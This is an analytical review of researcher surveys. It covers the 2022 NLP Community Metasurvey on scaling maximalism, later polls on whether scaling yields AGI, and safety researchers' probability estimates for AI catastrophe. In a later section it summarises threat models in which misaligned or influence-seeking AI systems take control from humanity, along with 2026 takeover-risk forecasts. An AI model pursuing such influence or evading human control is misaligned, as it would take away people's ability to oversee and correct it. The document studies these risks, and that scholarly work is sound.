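Respondents predicted on average that 47% of their colleagues would endorse scaling maximalism, but only 17% did. This 30-point gap is the largest in the survey. Michael and colleagues conclude that the community had accepted the lesson of Sutton's essay far less than it thought. At least four other explanations could account for some or all of the gap, and they can be checked against the rest of the results.

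The way the organisers averaged the predictions cannot explain much of the gap. They counted each prediction as the midpoint of its 20-point band, so 40–60% became 50%. A respondent's exact guess could be at most 10 points from the midpoint, so the true average must lie between 37% and 57%, at least 20 points above the actual 17%. If everyone had correctly predicted 17%, they would all have chosen 0–20%, and this method would have put the average too low, at 10%.

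Cautious guessing explains more. People who are unsure tend to pick a number near the middle, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge. Their 32 average predictions all lie between 35% and 73%, while actual agreement ranges from 17% to 89%. A straight line fitted to the other 31 statements gives approximately

predicted agreement = 21 + 0.5 × actual agreement,

with both figures in percentage points. For a statement with 17% support, the line gives a prediction of about 30%. Cautious guessing would thus account for about 13 of the 30 points. The remaining 17 are more than for any other statement, so respondents do seem to have made a particular mistake about scaling.

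By the same calculation, cautious guessing could explain some of the other gaps. Respondents underestimated by 14 points how many colleagues thought the field focused too much on scale, but their prediction of 58% is almost exactly what the line gives. But cautious guessing cannot explain their errors on the statements about linguistic structure and inductive biases. Close to 50% of respondents agreed with each statement, so someone who knew nothing and chose the middle band would have been right, whereas the average predictions were 38% and 37%.

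Michael and colleagues argue that the NLP community knows AGI and language understanding to be controversial, because average predictions for both came within two points of the actual result. On language understanding, however, 51% agreed, so respondents with no idea of their colleagues' views could have done just as well by guessing 50%. The same guess would have been off by 8 points on whether AGI should be a priority (58% agreed) and by 14 points on whether catastrophe is plausible (36% agreed). The accurate predictions for those two statements are therefore better evidence that respondents knew their colleagues' views.

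Respondents may instead have predicted the views of the whole field correctly, while the survey reached an unusual part of it. They had to estimate agreement among all recent ACL authors, but Michael and colleagues could compare those estimates only with the views of the people who answered. The sample was mostly academic, and company researchers might be keener on scaling than academics. A similar effect may explain the responses to the statement that private firms have too much influence. Respondents predicted 61% agreement, while 82% of academics and 58% of industry researchers actually agreed, so a sample with many more company researchers could have come close to the prediction.

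The sample would have to be extremely unbalanced for overall agreement with scaling maximalism among recent authors to reach 47%. Suppose that every respondent who endorsed it worked in industry. Industry respondents made up 22% of the sample, so about 77% of them would have endorsed it, while no academics would have. Even then, industry researchers would have to make up about 61% of all recent authors for overall agreement to reach that level. The real difference between sectors was probably much smaller, since none of the ten strongest links between opinions and demographic groups involves this statement. However, comparing groups would not reveal whether enthusiasts for scaling were less willing to answer the survey regardless of their sector or country.

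The extreme wording is harder to rule out as an explanation. A researcher who expected scaling to solve nine in ten important problems should have disagreed that it would solve practically any of them, so the 17% figure excludes many people who thought highly of scaling. Michael and colleagues reply that it is fair to compare this figure with the predicted one because respondents saw the same words when they made their predictions. But respondents might have noticed "any" when answering for themselves, and when predicting, only estimated how many of their colleagues were enthusiastic about scaling.

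That habit could also explain the errors on linguistic structure and inductive biases. To agree with those statements, people only had to believe that *some* important problems will require such methods. Respondents who were thinking about rival camps might have overlooked how easy that is to accept. They would then have been right about what their colleagues believed but wrong about how literally those colleagues would read the statements.

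The question about future advances is useful here because its answers contain no "any" or "some". Michael and colleagues asked respondents to rank the possible answers from most to least popular. Respondents expected hardware and data scaling to come first, but more people chose problem formulation and task design. Only 12% correctly ranked that answer first. One-fifth of respondents had put "other" at the top, apparently because they ranked the answers in reverse. The organisers corrected for this, which made little difference to the main pattern. Respondents similarly underestimated support for interdisciplinary work, by 29 points. Even among industry respondents, 68% agreed, well above the predicted 53%.

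NLP researchers therefore probably did overestimate their colleagues' enthusiasm for scaling, though by less than 30 points. Public debate may have misled them. The Decoder reported that in the months before the results appeared, people argued on Twitter about whether scaling up Gato, a DeepMind system that could perform many tasks, would lead to AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus mocked the idea as "Scaling-Uber-Alles". Respondents who followed such exchanges could easily have concluded that scaling maximalism had many supporters.

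Respondents who were more confident in their predictions were not more accurate. The 5% who were completely confident made the largest errors, averaging 20.9 points. Those who were only slightly confident were the most accurate, with an average error of 18.5 points.

In 2017, Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing between answers, which is to pick the one that turns out to be more popular than people predicted. Their reasoning is that a well-informed minority may know both the right answer and that most others will get it wrong. Applied to the metasurvey, the rule would favour the view that scaling is not enough and that some problems require linguistic structure. Michael and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, because the rule has a mixed record in forecasting. It works best when some people already know the answer, and in 2022 nobody knew what much larger models would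 be able to do.

### Two camps or many

Many of the answers fit a familiar division of researchers into optimists and pessimists about language models. To test this division, Michael and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the statements. These measure whether people who agree more strongly with one statement also tend to agree more strongly with another. They range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

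People who thought text-only models could understand language were more likely to see recent progress as a step towards AGI (correlation 0.42) and to endorse scaling maximalism (0.30). They were less likely to think that linguistic structure was necessary (−0.38) or that the field focused too much on scale (−0.35). The strongest correlation between statements in different parts of the survey (0.43) was between the views that the field focused too much on scale and that private firms had too much influence. This suggests that some opposition to scaling came from concern about who can afford it, as well as doubts about whether it works.

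None of these relationships is strong. Squaring a correlation shows roughly how much variation two sets of answers share, so a correlation of 0.43 means they share about 18%. Correlations between opinions and demographic groups were weaker, with none above 0.25 in either direction. Some results also did not fit the two camps. For example, people who thought most NLP research had dubious scientific value were more likely to believe that multimodal models could understand language (0.38), although one might expect critics of the field to be sceptical about its models.

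Michael and colleagues used principal component analysis to look for camps in all the answers at once. They represented each respondent by 101 numbers, with one from −1 (disagree) to 1 (agree) for each statement and a 1 or 0 for each demographic category. The first component is the weighted sum of these numbers that varies most between respondents. The second is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. If NLP researchers belonged to two camps and everyone within a camp gave the same answers, the first component would account for nearly all the variation in opinion.

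The first component accounted for 11.7% of the variance and the next three for 5.5%, 5.2% and 4.0%. It took 34 components to reach 80%. The first component's share would probably be somewhat larger without the demographic categories, which made up more than half of the 101 numbers and were only weakly related to opinion. Even so, you could predict little about most of a researcher's other views from whether they leaned towards optimism or pessimism about language models.

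Michael and colleagues named the first component "Scaling Maximalism", but the name is misleading. The answers that contributed most were that text-only and multimodal models could understand language, that the carbon footprint of training was not a major concern, that the field did not focus too much on scale, and that linguistic structure was unnecessary. The statement that scaling would solve practically any important problem was not among the top five. One likely reason is that most respondents rejected it, so it did little to distinguish them. The component describes general optimism about large models, which people could share without believing that scaling would be enough.

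Respondents who scored high on the second component thought AGI was important and getting closer, but also worried about misuse and carbon emissions. The belief that catastrophe was plausible contributed most visibly to the third component, which the organisers called "Deep Learning Pessimism". Respondents who scored high on this component also tended to think that most NLP research was dubious, that work on explaining models was on the wrong track, and that the field's future impact would not be good. People who found catastrophe plausible were also somewhat more likely to think AGI important and recent progress significant. But some NLP researchers who feared catastrophe seem to have had a low opinion of the field's methods, whereas alignment researchers usually base their threat models on the expectation that those methods will produce very capable systems.

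## Whether scaling is enough: polls and results since 2022

Only 17% of respondents to the NLP Community Metasurvey thought that scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in their field. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the survey closed, and language models have since become far more capable. Survey organisers have also put related questions to AI safety experts, to researchers in NLP and neighbouring fields, and to AI researchers in general.

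### The case on each side

People who think scaling is enough point to its record. Larger networks trained on more data have repeatedly done things that critics thought would require new methods, so supporters see little reason to expect the next obstacle to be different. IBM's *Beyond big models* associates this view with Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Adrià Garriga-Alonso made a similar argument about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, in one of Euan McLean's 17 interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*. He said that deep learning had delivered all the breakthroughs since 2010, and that there was no reason to expect a change before AI reached human level.

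Sceptics accept that scaling has worked so far but expect it to run into limits. Adam Gleave, another interviewee, pointed out that developers will eventually run out of training data. There may be enough to reach human-level AI, but if not, they will need systems that learn more efficiently. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* cites projections that human-generated data will probably run out by the end of the decade.

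Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Live Science that the basic problem lies in the networks. Current approaches, he said, all involve training "large feedforward circuits", in which information passes through a fixed series of steps in one direction. A short computer program can express some concepts by repeating a step as often as necessary. A feedforward circuit can't repeat steps, so it has to be enormous to represent such a concept even approximately, and what it learns has gaps. Russell says this is why ordinary players can easily beat "superhuman" Go programs. His argument applies less to a model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back, because the model then runs its circuit again for every word and can repeat steps.

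Gleave was also unsure whether skill at short tasks would carry over to long ones. Developers trained the models of the time on tasks like solving a textbook maths problem. He thought that if language models could progress from solving such problems to writing the textbook, they might eventually reach human level at any task.

### How many researchers hold each view

McLean conducted his interviews between March 2023 and February 2024. He looked for people with varied opinions and backgrounds and preferred senior ones, but was limited to those he could easily reach. Everyone he approached was already at least somewhat persuaded that AI poses an existential risk, and nobody from MIRI was available.

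Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be broadly similar to models such as GPT-4. They thought developers would at least have to adjust the network design and training process, improve reinforcement learning (training by reward), and add scaffolding (software that helps a model make and carry out plans). Two of the seven thought safety researchers should concentrate on this possibility however likely it was, because researchers can study how current models go wrong, which they can't do with a system that nobody has invented.

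Four interviewees leaned towards something quite different. Daniel Filan recalled that many people had once expected the first general AI to look like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because everyone was excited about that breakthrough. He suspected people were making the same mistake with language models. He also doubted that even human-level language models would be flexible enough to transform the economy. A company with an unlimited supply of graduates would soon run out of people to supervise them, and language models can't build phones or maintain servers.

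Other interviewees described what might be missing. Ryan Greenblatt thought models might have to reason in some form other than language, as people do when they rely on intuition or mental images. That would probably require a different network design that can store and rework abstract information. David Krueger expected human-level AI to include many components that nobody had invented yet, perhaps with many neural networks communicating with one another.

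The interviewees disagreed less about neural networks in general. Three of the four who discussed this expected human-level AI to consist of neural networks of some kind. Krueger was less sure, but still gave a 60–80% chance that developers would build it mainly from deep learning.

McLean did not cover every topic in every interview, so his counts, including the seven-to-four division, give only the minimum number of people who held a view and thought it important enough to mention. Seven interviewees at least partly accepted the story of takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly disagreed with it.

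Doubts about scaling were more common in a larger survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society that covers all of AI, including robotics, planning and automated logic. For its report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, as quoted in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026).

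That figure may describe far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% chose embodied AI (systems with a physical body, such as robots). If the share for the AGI theme was within that range, between about 150 and 260 people answered its questions.

Respondents also tended to choose themes close to their own work, which may have affected the results. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 79% said the topic was relevant to their research. Many of them favoured symbolic AI, an older approach in which programs manipulate explicit facts and rules, and 61.8% said human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority of AAAI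 respondents thought neural networks alone could not match human intelligence.

Live Science reported the results less carefully, attributing the 76% to all 475 researchers and changing "current AI approaches" to "large language models". The change in wording probably affects the conclusion little, since anyone who doubts all current approaches also doubts language models. But the article also reported that 79% of respondents thought perceptions of AI's capabilities did not match reality. Only the 36% who chose Brooks's theme had answered that question, so about 28% of all respondents gave this answer.

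### Whether current systems are intelligent

Researchers can also doubt scaling because they don't think it has produced intelligence so far. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed researchers about this between November 2024 and January 2025. They advertised it on social media and mailing lists and received 303 complete responses from researchers in fields including NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science. About four-fifths of respondents worked or studied in academia.

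Respondents first selected the abilities that mattered to their own idea of intelligence. Most chose generalisation (handling new types of data and situations, 86%), adaptability (83%) and reasoning (83%). For each ability, between 54% and 59% thought current systems lacked it. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on large language models were intelligent. When respondents considered a list of living and artificial things, the share who called language models intelligent fell between the shares for ants and amoebas.

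About 56% of students and 48% of postdoctoral researchers regarded current systems as intelligent, compared with about 23% of senior researchers. If today's students keep their views as they replace older colleagues, the balance of opinion could shift without anyone changing their mind, as partly happened in philosophy. But students may instead become more sceptical with experience, and a single survey can't distinguish these possibilities.

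Views also varied by field. Only about 14% of computational linguists and 27% of people who gave "AI" as their main field regarded current systems as intelligent, compared with about 45% of those in cognitive science. Researchers in human-computer interaction were the most positive, at 60%, but only eight of them responded.

The survey also asked about research goals and allowed more than one answer. Most respondents wanted to add to scientific knowledge (72.5%) or create useful technology (58.1%), and only 16.2%, or about 49 people, aimed to create intelligent technology. That group was more likely to regard current systems as intelligent, while researchers who studied how technology and society interact were more likely to disagree strongly with that view. Both associations were modest, at 0.21 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). People may try to build intelligent systems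 because they think the field is already succeeding, or they may judge current systems generously because they work on them.

Højer and colleagues also asked whether future systems "based on a similar technology" would be intelligent, and 40% agreed. This is their closest question to the scaling dispute, but "similar" could include systems that differ a great deal from current ones. Some respondents may also have thought intelligence has little to do with solving problems. A few added self-awareness or being alive to the list of criteria, and someone who requires those could deny that a model is intelligent while expecting it to solve every practical problem in NLP.

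### Why the figures do not form a trend

In 2022, 83% of NLP researchers who took a side rejected the strong claim for scaling. In the AAAI survey, 76% doubted that scaling would produce AGI. The polls differed in nearly everything that could affect the answers, so the lower figure does not show that researchers had become slightly less sceptical.

| Poll | Who answered | What they judged | Goal | Result |
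|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (2022) | 327 authors of recent ACL papers | Existing techniques, with any resources that could exist this century | Solving any important NLP problem | 17% thought them sufficient |
| *Big Picture AI Safety* (2023–24) | 17 AI safety experts | Whether the system will resemble current language models | Human-level AI | 7 roughly yes, 4 roughly no |
| Højer and colleagues (2024–25) | 303 researchers from several fields | Future systems based on similar technology | Intelligence, as each respondent understood it | 40% agreed |
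| AAAI (2025) | Some or all of 475 AI researchers | Scaling up current approaches | AGI | 76% thought success unlikely |

AGI is a more demanding goal than solving the important problems in NLP. An AGI that could do nearly everything people can do would presumably solve most of those problems, so researchers who think scaling will produce AGI should usually accept the 2022 claim as well. The reverse doesn't hold, because a system could handle language perfectly and still be unable to run a laboratory. On this basis, support for scaling should be lower in the AAAI survey than in 2022, but the extreme wording of the 2022 statement would have lowered support for it too. "Current approaches" had also changed by 2025, when developers were already selling models trained to reason before they answered.

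Højer and colleagues' own comparison with 2022 has the same weakness. They take it as a sign of change that only about a third of their respondents marked understanding as something current systems lacked, whereas the metasurvey had found an even split on whether text-only models could understand language. But the 2022 statement was about what some model could achieve in principle, and theirs was about existing systems. Respondents may also have left the box unticked because they were unsure. Even embodiment was left unticked by 47%, although a chatbot has no body.

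### What the models have done since

The leading language models are still large neural networks trained first to predict text, as they were in 2022. Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Many models now reason at length before answering, use tools such as web search, and carry out long, multi-step tasks as agents.

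Gleave's question about long tasks has largely been answered. By late 2026, models often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's four-and-a-half-hour sessions. Richard Ngo had told McLean that models did worse the longer a task took, and that AI would publish theoretical physics papers before it could work alone for a month.

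Supporters of scaling can claim much of the credit. Developers did not build a grammar or a theory of meaning into these models. Reinforcement learning was already well known in 2022, and Michael and colleagues cited it alongside language modelling as an example of recent large-scale work in their statement on AGI. Reinforcement learning also fits Sutton's advice to use general methods that exploit computation.

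People who thought new ideas were needed can point to the same models. The 2022 statement covered "established existing techniques", and using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length was not yet one of them. Developers would have had little reason to add this stage if larger text predictors had been enough. Russell told Live Science that gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after GPT-4's release, and the article described reasoning models as part of a promising way forward.

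Supporters of symbolic AI also have some evidence. AAAI's chapter on reasoning argued that language models produce plausible reasoning without guarantees, and that combining them with formal methods could help. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three Olympiad problems by writing proofs in the formal language of Lean, a program that provides such guarantees by checking each step against explicit logical rules. But the models that reached the gold-medal standard a year later wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so finding proofs at that level evidently doesn't require formal methods.

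Some of the evidence for a dead end is now out of date. Live Science reported that some survey respondents pointed to flat benchmark scores and the absence of the rumoured GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The release does not refute Russell's view of scaling, because developers changed their training methods while enlarging their models. Nobody knows how far the methods of 2022 would have gone with the same resources.

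Progress in mathematics and programming does not settle doubts about how well AI can handle the physical world. The Decoder's article on the AAAI report, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, noted that AI systems still lacked a deeper understanding of physical reality. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI argues that a system that only reads text or watches video cannot learn how to act for itself, because it misses the common sense that comes from interacting with the world. But the chapter finds no intrinsic obstacle so far to building embodied systems that perform as well as people.

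So far, AI development has most closely matched what McLean's seven interviewees described, which was large language models with better reinforcement learning and software that lets them act. This supports the 17% who endorsed scaling in 2022 only if a new combination of known techniques still counts as "established", and the survey didn't tell respondents whether it does.

The AAAI result is also hard to judge because researchers disagree about what would count as AGI. In a Nature commentary, four faculty members at the University of California, San Diego, from philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science, considered whether AGI had already arrived. Erika Johnson, writing about the commentary for the university, reports that judges in a March 2025 Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did actual humans. But respondents to the survey by Højer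 and colleagues generally rejected the Turing test as a measure of intelligence, and 62% thought that no adequate test existed.

### Which predictions can be checked

A few of the 2022 statements come with a date. The earliest is the claim, which 61% accepted, that one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 will "take clear inspiration" from recent linguistics or cognitive science. Anyone can count citations, but people may disagree about what counts as clear inspiration. Reinforcement learning, for example, owes part of its theory to psychological research on how animals learn. One could argue that today's models already qualify for that reason, or that they don't because their developers took the method from computer science.

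Two further predictions can be checked in 2032. Most respondents (82%) expected the most widely cited papers of the next ten years to come from industry rather than academia, and 30% expected an "NLP winter" within ten years. A larger share (62%) expected a winter within 30 years, by 2052. Some respondents suggested that a winter might come because NLP would merge with the rest of AI. In that case, jobs labelled "NLP" could disappear while the number of people doing similar work rose, and people could disagree about whether a winter had happened.

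The statement on scaling is hard to refute any time soon because it allows for any computing power and data that "could come to exist this century". People who believe it can answer each failure by saying that the models are not yet large enough. It would be confirmed early only if scaled-up versions of the 2022 techniques solved every important problem in NLP. The claims that linguistic structure and expert-designed biases will be necessary are also hard to refute, because they concern only "some" important problems. A model that translates well without explicit grammar shows that translation doesn't require it, but supporters can still expect that another problem will.

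## How likely safety researchers think an AI catastrophe is

In 2022, 36% of the NLP researchers who took a side found an AI catastrophe plausible this century. Safety researchers gave probabilities instead in three polls, held in August 2020, May 2021 and February 2026.

### Five routes to a catastrophe

By 2020, critics had challenged the best-known account of how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, and others had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts that few people had examined closely. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 leading AI safety and governance researchers to find out which accounts they considered most likely, and 75 replied (56%).

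Respondents assumed that such a catastrophe had happened and gave a probability for each of five routes:

- Superintelligence: a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, as in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name.
- Influence-seeking systems: developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. Once these are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humanity dies out or loses all control over its future.
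- Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
- War: advances in AI make a war between humans worse, and the people fighting it cause the catastrophe through their own deliberate actions.
- Misuse: someone intentionally uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside a war of that kind.

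The second and third scenarios come from *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, who was working on alignment at OpenAI at the time. A sixth option covered all other scenarios.

The median probabilities for the five scenarios were nearly equal, between 10% and 12.5%, but individual answers varied widely. 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and at least one respondent gave 70% or more to each scenario.

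An invented example shows how similar medians can hide opposed views. Suppose three researchers divide their probability among only three scenarios:

| | Superintelligence | War | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Ben | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Chloe | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Each of the three researchers is fairly sure of a different answer, yet the medians are identical. The medians add up to only 30%, which is a sign of disagreement, because they would add up to 100% if all three had given the same answers.

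The real poll shows a milder version of this pattern. Its six medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%, and each of the five named scenarios had a mean above its median because a minority of respondents gave it a large share. The sum is only a rough guide, since the organisers told respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

Estimates varied widely even without the extreme answers. The middle half of those for superintelligence ran from 5% to 20%, a range of 15 percentage points. For some other options, the range was as wide as 31 points.

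Respondents also had little confidence in their own figures, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die). The researchers were divided, but many might have changed their answers after a good argument or more thought.

"Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up.

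The first three scenarios involve AI systems that pursue the wrong goals and take control from people. The median respondent gave them a combined probability of 50%, leaving the other 50% for war, misuse and everything else.

Most respondents (69%) had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. This doesn't necessarily mean they had become less worried about it. Suppose a researcher once put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and attributed half of it to superintelligence. If she now puts the chance at 20% and attributes 30% of it to superintelligence, that share has fallen, but her probability of a catastrophe caused by superintelligence has risen from 5% to 6%. The organisers similarly suggested that respondents might have come to think other disasters would happen first.

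### Two questions about the value of the future

Nine months later, Bensinger asked two questions about how likely a catastrophe was. Both were about a future "drastically less" valuable than it might have been, in the first because of too little technical safety research and in the second because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended.

For the first question, respondents had to compare the future they expected with the future of a world that made an enormous research effort. Bensinger's example was 10,000 top researchers, running as computer emulations of human brains, who work on safety for 200 subjective years before anyone builds AGI. He asked both questions in case the answers differed. Someone who thinks AI might go wrong even after such an effort could give a lower probability for the first question than for the second.

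The 44 respondents gave a median of 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, with means of about 30% and 40%. Individual answers ranged from 1.9% and 2% for one respondent to 98% and 96% for another. On the second question, the mean was 80% among the five people who said they worked at MIRI and about 21% among those at OpenAI.

Some of the variation came from how respondents read the questions. One noted that "drastically less" could describe either a wonderful future that might have been far better or the destruction of the world, and answered 20% to both questions as a compromise between the two readings. Another answered 50% to the second question but would have said about 15% if it had excluded futures in which people never develop AI advanced enough to achieve what they want, which the respondent hardly considered misalignment.

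Respondents also disagreed about what research could accomplish. One answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, because technical research seemed necessary but far from sufficient. Another answered 10% and 5%, because research on such a large scale might also solve coordination failures unrelated to misaligned AI. A third answered 15% and 30%, imagining that researchers would hand a blueprint to developers who might not follow it. This respondent would have given about the same answer to both questions if the researchers had built the system themselves.

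Many others wrote that their estimates were unstable or might change with more thought. People who gave high probabilities left more substantive comments, so the published comments show the pessimists' reasoning more fully than the optimists'.

In 2017, Bensinger estimated that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, CHAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) would assign a probability above 10% to a claim similar to his first survey question. In the 2021 survey, 11 of the 19 researchers who named one of these employers (58%) did so, as did 10 of the 15 who did technical work (67%). He thought he had been too confident, and that opinion had probably also shifted since 2017.

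The result depends heavily on the phrase "more than", because the group is small and at least two of the technical researchers, one at CHAI and one at FHI, answered exactly 10%. If Bensinger had predicted "10% or more", at least 12 of the 15 technical researchers, or exactly 80%, would have qualified. In the whole group, at least 13 of 19 would have qualified, or 68%, which is still short of his prediction.

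### Why a broader question had a lower median

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. Their published summary did not include the result, but one of them gave it in the discussion of Bensinger's poll. The median was 10% and the mean was 23%.

This was puzzling because their question was broader. It covered any existential catastrophe, including one caused by war or misuse, that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Bensinger's second question covered only cases in which AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. A category is at least as probable as any part of it, yet the median for the broader category was a third as high.

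The organiser who supplied the figures thought several causes, including chance, had combined to produce the difference between the two polls. Some respondents in 2020 might have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, although the definition also covered survival with drastically reduced prospects. The two polls were meant to describe much the same outcome, but a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been may sound more likely than a catastrophe.

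He also pointed out that five of the 27 people who named an affiliation in 2021 (19%) worked at MIRI, Bensinger's employer, compared with one of 43 in 2020 (2%). Bensinger himself had suggested that respondents might have been influenced by a recent forum discussion or by knowing that he considered the risk high.

MIRI's larger share of respondents explains part of the difference. Without its five respondents, the mean for Bensinger's second question falls from 40% to about 35%. Also excluding everyone who gave no affiliation, since some of them may have worked at MIRI, lowers it to 28%, close to the 2020 mean of 23%. But the median for this smaller group is still 26%, compared with 10% in 2020, so the main open question is why so many people in the earlier poll gave very low answers.

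The format of the 2020 question may be one reason. Its respondents chose from a list of 33 probabilities that began at 0.0001%, while Bensinger's could type in any number. Bensinger pointed out that the list had fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could make low answers seem normal. The middle option was 20%, so someone who wanted to give a moderate answer might have chosen 20% from the list but typed 50% into an empty box.

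The populations also differed. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett approached more small organisations and more groups that did not focus mainly on advanced AI, but did not approach OpenAI or DeepMind. Before his poll, Bensinger suspected that the choice of organisations would make a large difference, and the gap between MIRI and OpenAI supports that suspicion.

A reader who had collected about 15 published estimates noticed that Bensinger's results were higher than most of them. People may hesitate to attach their names to alarming numbers, which could explain why named estimates are lower than those in polls. One researcher recalled feeling uneasy about entering 65% in the 2020 poll while expecting respected colleagues to enter 10%, even though he thought the poll was anonymous. Such unease is a weaker explanation for the gap between these two polls, because neither poll's organisers published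 respondents' names beside their answers.

In 2020, respondents also gave a median probability of 5% for a catastrophe within 50 years, compared with 10% overall, so they placed much of the danger after 2070. The median rose to 25% when they were asked to suppose that people associated with effective altruism and two related movements did no further work on AI safety or governance. Many respondents belonged to this community, and they evidently expected its work to prevent a large part of the risk.

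### The summit of February 2026

In the next poll, almost five years after Bensinger's, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, but nine people gave 70% or more.

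Nobody answered below 5%, which is unsurprising at a meeting for people who work on existential risk. Critics also thought the organisers had drawn attendees from too narrow a circle.

The question did not mention AI, though most attendees presumably had it in mind. One wrote that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". A third did not count it as disempowerment if humanity deliberately hands power to successors who share many of its values. So for some attendees, part of the 25% consists of futures they would not call catastrophes.

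The median year respondents gave for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

By a rough estimate, an attendee who expected AGI five years earlier than a colleague would on average have given a risk estimate seven or eight percentage points higher. That difference is small compared with the 36-point range spanned by the middle half of risk estimates. The calculation uses the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean. It was 24 points for risk and probably close to four years for timelines, judging by the middle half of the timeline answers.

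Attendees' AGI timelines made more difference to their views on how the field should spend its resources. On a scale from −2 (much less) to 2 (much more), the average rating for work on takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, slightly in favour of cutting it. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for this work. Those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer, and they account for almost all of the negative result.

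The second group may still have thought misaligned AI dangerous, because the organisers had asked about changes from current spending. One attendee reported favouring whatever seemed most neglected. A reader suggested that some people had imagined dividing a fixed budget, so they could mark one thing up only by marking another down. Attendees who want more spent on preventing people from using AI to seize power can still regard misaligned AI as the greater danger, if they think it already gets most of the money.

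### Forecasts since timelines shortened

In November 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their dates for very capable AI much closer. The change was prompted by a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI itself was causing most of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system so good that a company would rather keep it than keep a team of the world's best human researchers, would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, even the member of their group who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

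In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and at significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. At the time he headed the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking as a private citizen.

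Together these figures give a rough idea of how dangerous Christiano thinks superintelligence would be. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, a takeover risk of more than 10% and a one-in-three chance of superintelligence imply that, without a slowdown, superintelligence would lead to a takeover more than 30% of the time. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a higher figure, summarising Christiano's message as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

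Christiano had been sounding more worried for some time. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported in September that Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A week before the podcast appeared, he told a Toronto audience that there was a high risk of a takeover within three years, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

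His figure for the next year is hard to reconcile with the typical answer at the summit. Suppose an attendee had answered 25% for the risk by 2100, then accepted a 10% risk of a takeover in the next year and counted a takeover as permanent disempowerment. To keep her total at 25%, she would have to put the risk for the rest of the century at about 17%, assuming humanity got through the year. She would probably raise her total instead.

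Other safety researchers have recently given figures that look similar but describe different events:

| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | AI takeover | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
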